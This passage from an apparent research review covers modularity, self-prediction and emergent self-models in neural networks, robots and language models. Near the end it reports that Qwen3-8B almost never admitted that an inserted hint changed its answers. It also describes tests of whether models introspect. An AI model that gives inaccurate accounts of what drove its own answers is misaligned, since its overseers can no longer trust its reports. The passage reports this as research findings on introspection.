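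The results on Command A+ differ from those of Han and colleagues, who found groups of specialised neurons, partly because the two tests used different standards. Han and colleagues compared average losses within and across domains, while the test on Command A+ can disqualify a family because of the single worst loss elsewhere. The result for Arabic does fit the findings of Armstrong and colleagues, who found neurons specialised for languages and code but not for academic subjects. Arabic has its own script, so a router can recognise it from the tokens alone, while mathematics, code and general reasoning probably share some of their calculations.

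Command A+ saves computation on every token by leaving most of its experts idle, whatever those experts specialise in. Only one of six families clearly specialised in its intended area, so limiting how many parts are active does not by itself divide the work by language or ability. It could still divide the work more finely. Salomone and colleagues cite work by Jeremy Herbst and colleagues that describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, which families based on broad subjects could miss.

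### Separate copies of the same function

A network can have specialised parts and still be wasteful if it builds the same part twice. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested for this in 2020 by examining individual weights, because two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections without sharing a computation. They froze a trained network, chose one task, and trained a mask to keep or remove each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights the task didn't need. The remaining weights were the module for that task.

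A feedforward network had to add two pairs of numbers, with a + b at one set of outputs and c + d at another. A single adder could have served both pairs, but the network learned addition separately for each. When the researchers removed the weights it used for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair was still 94%.

When a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between. Networks thus developed specialised parts for different functions but often failed to reuse a part for the same function. In another experiment, networks learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. They shared few weights between tasks until they ran out of unused ones, even though a new first layer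 could have undone each shuffle and left the rest of the network unchanged.

A single adder would need fewer weights than two, so the duplicate is evidence that ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to save weights when it has spare capacity. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network must also learn to route different inputs to the shared part and its results to different outputs. The later theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which shared pathways learn faster, is consistent with this because it assumes the routing is already in place.

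Recurrent networks have since provided clear cases of reuse. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks trained on 15 tasks and found that tasks with similar steps used the same patterns of changing activity. For example, several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with a different position for each direction. Disabling one cluster of neurons impaired only tasks with a delayed response, and it changed activity during the response but barely affected activity during the earlier stimulus period.

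The two results are compatible. The recurrent networks used the same inputs and outputs for every task, so reusing a part required little extra routing. In the addition experiment, each pair had its own inputs and outputs. Networks may therefore reuse a part when the task already brings the signals to the same place, rather than whenever reuse would save weights.

### What each kind of separation could save

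Using separate neurons for each function can save wiring because, as Saha and colleagues note, a later circuit that needs only one function can connect only to that function's neurons. If 15 of 256 neurons carried the information about motion, a later neuron would need at most 15 connections to read it. If the same information occupied a 15-dimensional subspace spread over all 256 neurons, the later neuron would generally need 256 connections, about 17 times as many.

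Separate neurons can also reduce activity, because the neurons for an unused job can stay inactive. Separate subspaces within shared neurons do not reduce activity in this way. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues implies that a penalty on squared activity favours neither arrangement in tanh networks, but can favour one of them when activity cannot go negative.

Driscoll and colleagues combine the two explanations, suggesting that interference leads networks to separate computations and efficiency makes that separation visible in single neurons. They also found clusters in tanh networks that did not line up with individual neurons. They suggest that, to perform well, a network must use subspaces at right angles to each other for computations that might otherwise interfere. If neurons' activity cannot be negative, penalising it would then favour lining these subspaces up with individual neurons.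 The non-negative tanh networks in the 2019 study are difficult to reconcile with this account, unless it also matters that their activity levels off.

A short calculation shows why right angles help. When gradient descent corrects an output during task A, it changes the weights leading to that output in proportion to the layer's current activity, h_A. The output's response to task B's activity, h_B, then changes in proportion to

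h_A · h_B,

the sum over all neurons of the product of their activities in the two tasks. This is zero when the two patterns are at right angles, however many neurons they share. In the rotated two-neuron code, a lies along (1, 1) and b along (1, −1), so the product is 1 − 1 = 0. In the code that needed a general linear map, a lies along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), and the product is 1. Learning about a would then also change the response to b. So subspaces that separate only under a general linear map, like those for motion and colour, provide less protection from interference than subspaces at right angles. Even right angles protect only the weights that read from the layer, and not necessarily those that feed into it.

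Networks can also prevent interference between tasks without using separate neurons for each task. In the 2019 study, Yang's group trained some networks on tasks one after another, using a technique that protects the weights important for earlier tasks. These networks remembered the earlier tasks better, but most of their neurons served both of two context-dependent tasks, whereas many neurons in networks trained without the technique served only one.

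## Experiments that train networks to predict their own activity

Experiments on modularity usually add pressure for efficiency and check whether modules form. In the main experiment on activation self-prediction, Premakumar and colleagues instead gave networks a self-model and checked whether the networks became more efficient.

### A second loss for self-prediction

The networks learned classification and self-prediction together, with the total loss

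L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (â_i − a_i)².

L_c is the classification loss, a_i is the activity of one of the n chosen neurons, and â_i is the network's prediction of that activity. The constants w_c and w_s weight the classification loss and the self-prediction loss. Gradient descent can reduce the self-prediction loss either by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict.

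The researchers used two image tasks and one text task. They trained each version ten times and compared it with networks that did not predict themselves.

| Task | Network | w_s | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 neurons | 1 to 50 | Small, but the two smallest sizes often failed to learn at 20 and 50 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an extra layer of 2,000 neurons | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
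| Favourable and unfavourable film reviews (IMDB) | A simple text network with 128 hidden neurons | 100 or 500 | Slight improvement |

The first measure of complexity was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means more weights are close to zero, so some of that layer's inputs have little effect on the network's output.

The second measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), reflects how many of a network's parameters matter to its loss. Suppose a network has two weights and its lowest possible loss is zero. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can take any value, and the settings fill a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the circle's area 100 times smaller but the strip's only ten times smaller. The RLCT is the power of ε in the area, which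 is 1 for the circle and 1/2 for the strip. A lower RLCT means that the weights can change more without raising the loss.

Networks that predicted themselves had a narrower spread of weights and a lower RLCT on all three tasks. Raising w_s reduced the RLCT further, except in the small digit networks that failed to learn. It also usually narrowed the spread further, though not consistently on CIFAR-10.

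The RLCT results are less certain than the weight measurements. Researchers can only estimate the RLCT of a real network, by making random changes around its trained weights and recording how the loss changes. Premakumar and colleagues chose the settings for this procedure partly by eye, and a standard check on the sampling gave low values, though they doubt the check is informative here. The comparisons within each task are probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

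Neither measure includes the extra weights that the self-model needs. Leaving out biases, the largest digit network needs 784 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 406,528 weights to classify images. Predicting 512 activities from 512 neurons takes another 262,144, or 64% more. The researchers removed these extra outputs before measuring complexity, which makes the comparison between classifiers fair but means that "parameter-efficient" describes the network without its self-model.

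The self-model depended entirely on the loss term that trained it. If that term's weight, w_s, were zero, no error signal would reach the extra outputs, and weight decay would shrink the weights feeding them toward zero. In this setup, pressure for efficiency alone would remove the self-model rather than create it.

### Predicting activity or shrinking it

A network can reduce its self-prediction loss without learning anything about itself. If it always guesses zero, gradient descent can make the guesses accurate by making the activity small. Engineers can get the same effect with activation regularisation, which penalises activity directly. For one neuron, the two losses are

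- self-prediction: (â − a)²
- activation regularisation: a².

The self-prediction loss is identical to activation regularisation when the prediction is zero. If the prediction is instead a multiple of the activity, â = ua, the loss becomes (1 − u)²a², which is activation regularisation with its strength multiplied by (1 − u)². At u = 1/2, the penalty is a quarter as strong. At u = 1, the network copies the activity to its output, and the loss is zero however large the activity is.

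In the digit networks, the layer that makes the predictions receives the activity it has to predict, so it could predict perfectly by copying its input. This is a problem for any interpretation of the result, because copying requires no model of how the network works and would put no pressure on the network to become simpler.

The researchers replied that their networks did not learn to copy exactly. If W is the table of weights that turns the activities A into predictions, and E is the difference between W and an exact copy, the gradient for W is

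2EAAᵀ.

This depends on how the neurons' activities vary together, whereas the gradient of weight decay depends only on the weights. They argued that gradient descent has to balance this pressure against the classification task, so it reaches a local optimum instead of an exact copy. In their networks, E did not approach zero during training. They also found similar benefits when the networks had to predict the activity of earlier layers, which the final layer does not receive directly.

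The one-neuron case shows how a network could end up not copying, but it supports the objection. If gradient descent adjusts u and a directly, at the same rate and in very small steps, a² − (1 − u)² stays constant. If the neuron starts at u = 0 and a = 2, it learns to copy, and its activity falls only to √3, about 1.73. If it starts at u = 0 and a = 0.5, its activity shrinks to zero while u rises only to 0.13. In a real network, the classification task would stop useful activity from vanishing, but self-prediction could still reduce it.

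A nonzero E is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction error depends on E multiplied by the activity. If two neurons always have the same activity, the network can predict each one perfectly from their average, using weights of 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 1 and 0. E is then nonzero, even though the predictions are the same as if the network had copied each neuron's activity.

Shrinking activity does not explain the narrower spread of weights as easily. A network with half the activity needs output weights twice as large to give equally confident answers, which should widen the spread. But gradient descent changes those weights in proportion to the activity, so smaller activity also slows their growth. The networks may have kept their weights small by giving less confident answers, which would not show up in accuracy alone.

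The most useful control would train the same networks with activation regularisation, adjusting its strength until their average activity matched that of the self-predicting networks. If both groups had equally low complexity, self-prediction would have added nothing beyond its effect on average activity. The researchers said they planned to make this comparison. A second control would have each network predict activity recorded from a separate network of the same design, a similar task in which it could not make the target easier to predict.

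If self-prediction works by reducing activity, it might also produce modules, since Dorrell et al. and Qian et al. found that penalties on activity can separate functions. Premakumar et al. did not measure modularity.

*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) uses a related method on language models, though it is not a replication. It adds a loss that makes a model's internal states predictable from its earlier ones. This avoids two weaknesses of the original design. The model cannot copy the answer, because the prediction uses only the past. Shrinking its activity doesn't help much either, because the method adds noise to each state and measures the error relative to that noise. Halving the states, the predictions and the noise together therefore leaves the loss unchanged. To lower the loss, the model has to reduce the amount of unpredictable information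 it passes on while still predicting the next token. As in the original design, however, the experimenters put the self-prediction into the loss.

### Agents with a model of their own attention

Many networks have an attention mechanism, which gives some information more influence than the rest. Michael Graziano, who co-wrote the self-prediction study, developed attention schema theory. It holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, called an attention schema. Several groups have built such schemas into artificial agents.

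In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained agents to follow a falling ball and catch it with a paddle. Noise covered the picture except inside a small spotlight that the agent could move. Some agents also received a second picture showing the spotlight's position, which served as the attention schema. After 150,000 practice games, these agents scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball. Agents that trained without the second picture scored about 0.4, although they could in principle have found the spotlight by looking for the area without noise.

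This result shows that accurate information about attention can make a task much easier to learn. But the experimenters supplied the schema, so the agents did not have to build it. The agent also moves the spotlight, just as it moves the paddle, so the schema is closer to a model of the body than to a prediction of the network's own activations.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent would learn to track its own spotlight. They replaced the accurate second picture with one containing a black square that the agent could move separately. The reward did not require the square to follow the spotlight.

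| Condition | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always shows the spotlight's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

Moving the square randomly is a better control than removing it, because the agent still receives the kind of picture it trained on. The square did not follow the spotlight exactly, but it helped reveal the spotlight's position. A separate network could work out the position 60% of the time from the main picture alone and 81% of the time from both pictures.

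The agent relied on the square most when half the pixels were noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was easy to see, and moving the square at random hardly affected the scores. This fits the condition suggested by Nayebi's theorems, that an agent needs to track its own state only when success depends on that state and other information does not reveal it. But the square still carried information about the spotlight when the agent barely needed it, so usefulness may not fully explain why the square carried that information.

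Of the attention experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a learner builds a self-model because it needs one. However, Piefke and colleagues made the square the same size as the spotlight, started it in the same place and allowed it only three moves. A separate network could identify the spotlight's position from the square 61% of the time with learned moves, but also 40% of the time with random ones. The agent had no memory of earlier pictures, so it may have used the square partly as external memory. They trained only one agent at each noise level. Using the square carried no penalty, so the agent was under pressure to perform well but not to be efficient.

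### Predicting attention in cooperative tasks

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) used an explicit loss to train networks to predict their own attention. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* compares five designs in games where agents had to cooperate to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. In the schema design, a recurrent network predicted the output of the attention mechanism and could also switch off parts of its attention. This design performed best, but the researchers called the results preliminary and its advantage marginal. A version that predicted attention without controlling it was not among the best, so the ability to switch attention off may have mattered more than the prediction.

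In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted this design to image classifiers. They recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and trained another, the receiver, to distinguish the recordings from scrambled versions. Receivers were right 80.9% of the time when both networks had a schema, 70.6% when only the sender had one, 54.6% when only the receiver had one, and 52.8% when neither did. Guessing would give 50%. The schema therefore mainly made a network's attention easier for other networks to recognise.

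The schema did not improve ordinary image classification or retraining on a new classification task. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain did not come simply from a more complex network. But the control networks lacked both the prediction loss and the mechanism that switches attention off. That mechanism sets some attention scores to exactly zero, and scrambling might disrupt the resulting pattern in an obvious way. Testing a network with the switching mechanism but no prediction loss would show whether self-prediction mattered.

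In a second task, two networks took turns colouring the same picture and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more pixels while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the schema made the partner easier to predict.

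*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) reports better accuracy and faster learning on ordinary classification. Its module matches a transformer's attention scores to a limited list of learned patterns, reconstructs the scores from those patterns and adds the result to the original scores. Because the list is limited, the module can't copy the scores exactly. However, the module also adds trainable layers and changes the attention calculation, so the gain could come from either change instead of from having a model of attention.

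Later accounts sometimes overstate these findings. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, write that attention schemas have "consistently resulted in improvements in cooperative tasks", but two of the four studies they cite used agents that played alone. They also credit Premakumar and colleagues with showing that self-modelling networks become more predictable to others. Premakumar and colleagues only proposed this, and their study included no other agents.

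### Learning from damage to oneself

Copying a network's current activity is a less effective way to model what would happen if part of the network failed. In self-interventional learning, which Tomaszewski introduced in August 2026, a system builds such a model by disabling its own parts and learning from the results. The main experiments used an artificial network of 24 components whose roles Tomaszewski knew but the learner did not.

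The method measures how two parts interact by comparing the harm from disabling both with the harm from disabling each alone:

J = c(both) − c(first) − c(second).

If two parts back each other up, disabling either one alone might cause no harm while disabling both causes harm of 0.3, so J is 0.3. The learner correctly identified the direction of the interaction in 58 of 60 backup pairs, but in only 18% of pairs whose parts work only together. In those pairs, disabling either part causes most of the harm that disabling both would, so J is negative.

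Tomaszewski also shuffled the records so that the observed effects no longer matched the parts that caused them. The average prediction error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, which shows that the learner used real information about the network's organisation. Yet a much simpler rule, adding the harms from disabling each part alone, was more accurate than the learned model on most new pairs, with an error of 0.004 compared with 0.027. The learned model did better on a selected set of pairs that included strong interactions, which explains why it led to better decisions than the simple rule only when those decisions involved backup parts.

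In the experiments on learning and decisions, the self-model was a set of decision trees trained on the results of the damage. The self-model was therefore a separate program attached to the network, not a component that the network had developed.

Tomaszewski tested a related method on image networks, which used predictions to choose which neurons to duplicate as protection against damage. On pictures of clothing, the method preserved 0.55 percentage points more accuracy than choosing the best of the repairs already tried. In 82 runs on CIFAR-10, the difference was only 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.37. Ordinary dropout, which requires no self-model, preserved 4.4 points more than the learned method.

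## Self-related components that appear without being trained for

In most of the experiments on self-prediction and attention, researchers supplied the self-model or added a loss to train it. A more direct test of the efficiency explanation is to penalise energy use alone and see whether a predictor develops. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which some neurons predict incoming signals and cancel them, so that only the prediction errors travel further.

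### Networks trained only to save energy

The networks had 784 neurons, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. The digits appeared in counting order from a random starting point, with 0 following 9, so a network that kept track of the sequence could predict the next digit. Each neuron received the brightness of its own pixel through a connection that training could not change, which stopped the network from saving energy by ignoring the image. Training adjusted only W, the weights between the neurons:

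p_t = W h_{t−1},  a_t = x_t + p_t,  h_t = max(0, a_t).

Here x is the input from the pixels, p is the input from other neurons, a is the total input and h is the resulting activity. The networks were trained only to minimize the average absolute value of a over all neurons and time steps.

Penalising activity alone would have allowed a wasteful solution. If a pixel sends 0.8 and the other neurons send −0.8, the total input is zero and the neuron is silent. If the other neurons send −5, the neuron is also silent, but the signals silencing it are much stronger. A loss that penalises total input is 0 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Ali and colleagues estimated each network's energy use by weighting activity by one third and signal transmission between neurons by two thirds. By this measure, networks trained to reduce total input used less energy than networks trained to reduce activity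 alone.

The networks learned to inhibit the neurons that the next digit would excite, and did so more accurately as they saw more of the sequence. The neurons also took on different roles. An average of 17 neurons, which Ali and colleagues classified as prediction units, had a total input that stayed away from zero for at least one digit, even though this increased the loss. They were mostly at the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always black. About 552 others were error units, which responded differently when a wrong digit interrupted the sequence.

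With the prediction units disabled, the networks still used less energy on the second digit than on the first, but their energy use did not fall further as the sequence continued. Disabling the same number of other neurons had little effect. The remaining error units could evidently make a rough, immediate prediction by inhibiting one another, while the prediction units combined evidence over a longer time. The results were similar with colour photographs, although those networks had only about two prediction units among 3,072 neurons. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) extended the approach to neurons that communicate in brief pulses, in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*.

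This is good evidence that a penalty can lead a network to divide its work, but weaker evidence that efficiency produces prediction. The total input is x + p, so making it small is the same as making −p a good prediction of x. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that in their setup there is little or no difference between saving energy and predicting the input. They correctly reply that the loss does not require separate prediction and error units, but it does reward prediction directly, as in activation self-prediction.

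Another of their results counts against a general link. Networks trained to reduce activity and the squared size of their weights could reach nearly the same energy use, but through broad inhibition instead of targeted predictions. So prediction was not the only energy-efficient solution, even by the researchers' own measure.

### Predicting the effects of eye movements

These networks predicted only the outside world. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) added information about the viewer's own movements. Their recurrent network processed photographs through a window half as wide and half as high as the picture. The window moved through seven positions chosen by a separate model of human gaze. Before each movement, the network received a copy of the movement command, which gave the horizontal and vertical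 distance to the next position. Training again minimised the average size of the neurons' total input.

The network learned to inhibit the neurons that the next view would excite, including in photographs it had never seen. It used less energy than a version trained without the movement commands. After training, its energy use rose when the commands did not match the movements, so it was not just cancelling an average picture.

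The network also tracked the position of its viewing window. The commands gave only distances, so it had to add them up to get the position. For example, if the window starts at the centre and moves 30 pixels right and then 50 left, it ends up 20 pixels left of the centre. A linear readout of the network's activity explained 91% of the variation in horizontal position and 93% in vertical position.

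A few neurons were responsible for much of this ability. Nortmann and colleagues disabled the 22 of 4,096 neurons that contributed most to the readout. The correlation between the network's inhibition pattern and the ideal pattern for the next view fell from 0.46 to 0.05, and the network instead inhibited the view it already had. Disabling 22 random neurons made no notable difference. The position neurons were more active than average, which added to the energy penalty, but they saved more energy elsewhere.

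Networks trained to recognise objects, or to represent views of the same scene similarly, did not develop the position code. This shows that the code depends on the training objective, but not that it depends on energy, because neither alternative required the network to predict its next view. A better control would train the network to predict the next view with no energy penalty. That network might well develop the same code, since predicting the next view and minimising energy are closely related objectives.

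The network has a minimal action model, in that it predicts how a movement will change its input. It does not choose the movements, and the position code describes where a window is in a picture. If the images had come from a camera steered by someone else, and the network had received that person's commands, the training data and the result would have been identical. The experiment did not require the network to represent its own activity, and the researchers did not test whether it could.

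Training a network to predict can also lead it to distinguish an arm from other objects, even with no energy penalty. In *Neural Fields as World Models*, Nunley (2026) trained a network to predict images of a moving arm and a falling ball. Four of the network's 32 maps of the scene were multiplied by motor commands. After training, the two maps linked to commands that bend the joints were about 2.2 and 1.5 times as active over the arm, relative to the ball, as expected from the reconstructed image. The two maps linked to commands that stiffen the joints showed no significant preference, probably because stiffening a joint hardly changes the picture. Nunley never labelled the arm as part of the body during training, but did build in the link between commands and maps.

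### From built-in self-models to a stable group of neurons

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that used a model of its own shape to recover from damage. A later arm from Lipson's laboratory moved at random along about a thousand paths and used the recordings to train a model of itself, according to Columbia Engineering. Columbia Engineering also reports that another of the laboratory's robots took about three hours to learn what space its body would fill after different commands. In all three projects, the engineers decided in advance that the robot would have a self-model.

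Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) asked whether something similar could develop inside an ordinary controller. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob (hop up and down), repeating the sequence 50 times. The controller had two hidden layers of 150 neurons. When performance at one behaviour stopped improving, they switched to the reward for the next one and kept the controller's weights. They did ten such runs. Control robots practised a single behaviour for the same number of training phases, with eight runs for walking.

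To find groups, the researchers gave every trained controller the same set of observations, drawn from all three behaviours. They linked two neurons in a layer if their activities had a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, and counted all neurons joined by a chain of links as one group. A group can therefore include neurons whose activities are uncorrelated. For example, if neuron B has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and C, all three belong to the same group, even if A and C are almost uncorrelated.

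A neuron's role can move to a different neuron during training, so the researchers also had to match neurons between successive controllers. They chose the one-to-one matching that made the paired neurons' activities most similar overall. Each pair's persistence score was the average of two similarities, one between the neurons' activities and one between their patterns of correlation with the rest of the layer. A score of 100% means no change.

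The largest group in each layer was the most persistent. Across 916 changes of behaviour, its average score was 16.9 percentage points higher than that of the remaining neurons. The group grew during early training and levelled off at about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In the walking-only robots, the largest groups stayed small. In the first layer, their scores were almost the same as those of the other neurons, and in the second they were only modestly higher.

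The gap was consistent across changes of behaviour, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also report a p-value of about 10^−5956, which they say is only a descriptive measure of consistency. The calculation treats all 916 changes as independent, although they come from only ten runs.

Part of the gap could come from the matching procedure. If a neuron in a large group of similar neurons changes, the procedure can often pair its old role with another member of the group, while a neuron with an unusual role has fewer good substitutes. The single-task robots don't control for this because their largest groups were small. Matching controllers from separate runs would help, because they share no training history, so any gap between them could not come from neurons that persisted through a change of task.

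### What freezing and damaging the group did

Persistence describes only the neurons' activity, so Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. In one test, they froze either the largest group or a similar number of other neurons while the robot learned its next behaviour. If the group holds something reusable, freezing it should interfere less with learning. It did, but the median advantage was only 1.6% of the period over which they compared the robots.

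In the other test, the researchers replaced the chosen neurons' weights with random ones of similar size. Damaging the largest group was worse than damaging other neurons, by a median of 0.6% of the window. When they repeatedly resampled their data, the freezing result kept its direction 92.7% of the time and the damage result 91.3%. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but they are small and much less striking than the persistence gap, and the evidence for them is modest.

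The persistence gap also appeared in other robots. A six-legged robot with 18 joints learned the same three behaviours in six runs, and its largest group was again more persistent than the rest. A simulated arm learned four sets of three to five tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a plug, with three runs per set, and the gap appeared in every set. However, the researchers report single-task controls only for the four-legged robot, so the replications show that a stable group exists but not that varied tasks produced it. The correlation threshold was 0.7 for the four-legged robot, 0.55 for the six-legged one and 0.9 for the arm, but the results for the two walking robots held over a range of thresholds.

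### Is the stable group a model of the robot?

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the largest group the "self". Like Schmidhuber, they start from the idea that the self is constant in experience, so whatever stays the same while a robot learns different behaviours is a candidate for its self. The robot's body stayed the same, but so did the simulated floor, gravity and friction. All three rewards also penalised rough or rapidly changing movements, so neurons that helped to keep any movement smooth would have been useful throughout.

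The group could instead be a shared backbone, a set of general calculations that every task uses. An image classifier that learns one set of categories after another might keep its edge detectors throughout. If persistence were enough to identify a self, those edge detectors would count as the classifier's self, even though it has no body. The small effects of freezing and damage fit this explanation equally well, because freezing any shared backbone would do little harm, while damaging it would hurt performance.

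The researchers argue that neurons active together across several behaviours are not producing the output for just one of them, and conclude that these neurons probably help coordinate a stable representation of the robot's own state and movement. The first step is sound, but it only rules out neurons specific to one behaviour. The remaining neurons could be a backbone shared across behaviours rather than a model of the body.

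The method also makes it hard to find a representation of the body's permanent features. The researchers excluded neurons whose activity hardly varied, since correlations between such neurons are unreliable. This would have excluded a neuron that represented only the length of a leg, because that length never changed. The group can contain neurons that represent changing quantities, such as posture or speed, but fixed facts about the body are more likely to be in the weights, where a measure of activity cannot isolate them. The walking-only robots also had to control the same body, and they did so without a large stable group.

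A definition based on control would be more specific. Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025) use one in *MARTI-5*, which describes a hand-built agent without a neural network that plays simple video games. The agent treats part of its input as itself if knowing its last action makes that part much easier to predict. The measure is

log₂ [P(next state | current state and action) / P(next state | current state)],

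and the average must be at least 1 bit, meaning that knowing the action typically doubles the probability. In Pong, suppose the next position of the agent's own racket has a probability of 0.3 without knowledge of the action and 0.9 with it. The score is then log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The opponent's racket scores about zero, and so would gravity, however constant it is. Pivovarov and Shumsky wrote this rule into the agent, so it is no evidence that a self-model emerges, but researchers could use a similar rule to check what the stable neurons in a robot represent.

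### The missing control

The most informative experiment would change the body while keeping the tasks the same. Researchers could lengthen a robot's legs or disable one of its joints while it continued to walk, wiggle and bob. If the stable group is a body model, it should change when the body changes. The reverse experiment would keep the body the same while the robot learned entirely new tasks, and the group should then remain stable.

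Even this would not be quite enough, because longer legs make every task a different control problem, so a shared backbone might have to change as well. A third condition could keep the body and the tasks the same but change the floor's friction enough to reduce performance as much as the longer legs do. A body model should change more in response to the legs than to the floor, while there is no particular reason to expect this of a general backbone. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues leave joint damage, friction changes and reconfigured bodies to future work.

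Training one controller on many bodies is already practical. Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *PolyMorph*, trained a single walking controller for robots with two, three and four legs. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) adds a module that infers the body's physical properties from recent observations, so the controller can adapt while walking. But PolyMorph's controller receives a description of each body, and the second project trains its module to infer one. An experiment on emergence would have to leave out both the description and the training to infer it. The controller would need some memory, because a single observation may not reveal which body it has. Since the body would vary, a neuron that represented leg length would no longer have constant activity, and the grouping method could detect it.

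### Reuse under changing tasks

The robot experiment does not directly test efficiency, because the researchers varied how many behaviours the robot learned and kept the penalties the same. It is more like the evolutionary experiments that changed goals than those that penalised connections. Reuse is enough to explain the stable group. When the robot begins learning a new behaviour, gradient descent starts from the existing weights and tends to leave those that already work mostly unchanged.

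Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found the stable group most consistently in medium-sized networks. Very small networks could not learn the behaviours reliably, and the researchers suggest that very large ones were under less pressure to reuse neurons. This suggests that limited capacity encourages sharing, but network size also affects how fast a network learns and how much each weight has to change. A better test of economy would repeat the cycle of behaviours with networks of one size and vary only a penalty on weights or activity.

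There is some evidence that a body model can save parameters once engineers have built it in. *Body Schema Policy* (2026) describes a humanoid robot controller whose internal layout follows the robot's joints. It matched a large pretrained model on nine whole-body tasks with 75 times fewer parameters and no pretraining on robot data. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the body model may not account for the whole saving. The advantage also shrank when the controller had to issue abstract commands that did not correspond to particular body parts. A network that starts without this layout would still have to develop it during training.

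## Whether language models monitor their own internal states

A language model's account of its own thinking may only echo its training text, and it can leave out things that clearly affect the model's answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, and balanced the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time. When they asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint, it answered yes 0.4% of the time.

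Better tests compare a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's, or change the model's internal state and check whether its report changes too.

### Predicting and explaining oneself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as what the second letter of their answer to a prompt would be, without letting them write out the answer. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. On new sets of questions, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With more training data, GPT-4o levelled off at about 35%.

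The advantage was limited to simple questions. The models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-prediction also need not involve monitoring. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model computes the answer it would give and then extracts the second letter. A network can simulate itself well by running the same calculation, which requires no component that detects its current state.

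Li and Guo's group trained models to explain their internal workings. In one test, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of its activity with activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of". An explainer, either a copy of that model or a different model, had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. The table compares the two kinds of explainer after training and includes the self-prediction results.

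| What the explainer predicts | Model it explains | Copy of the same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of the answer | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| A property of the answer | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Effect of replacing activity | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of replacing activity | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
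| Effect of removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Models usually explained themselves better than another model could, but Llama 3.1 8B was so poor at the hint task that Qwen explained it better. Without special training, the two models correctly predicted the effect of replaced activity only 3% to 5% of the time. Training on tens of thousands of examples was enough to improve this, so the models probably already had most of the information they needed, and ordinary training had done little to make them report it.

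Their learned ability still falls short of monitoring. The explainer received the replacement activity as an extra input from a frozen copy of the model, so it was not reading its own current state. It also did not depend heavily on that input. Without the input, Qwen still predicted its own answers correctly 59.9% of the time, more often than Llama did with it. Much of the advantage may again come from self-simulation.

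### Adding a concept to a model's activity

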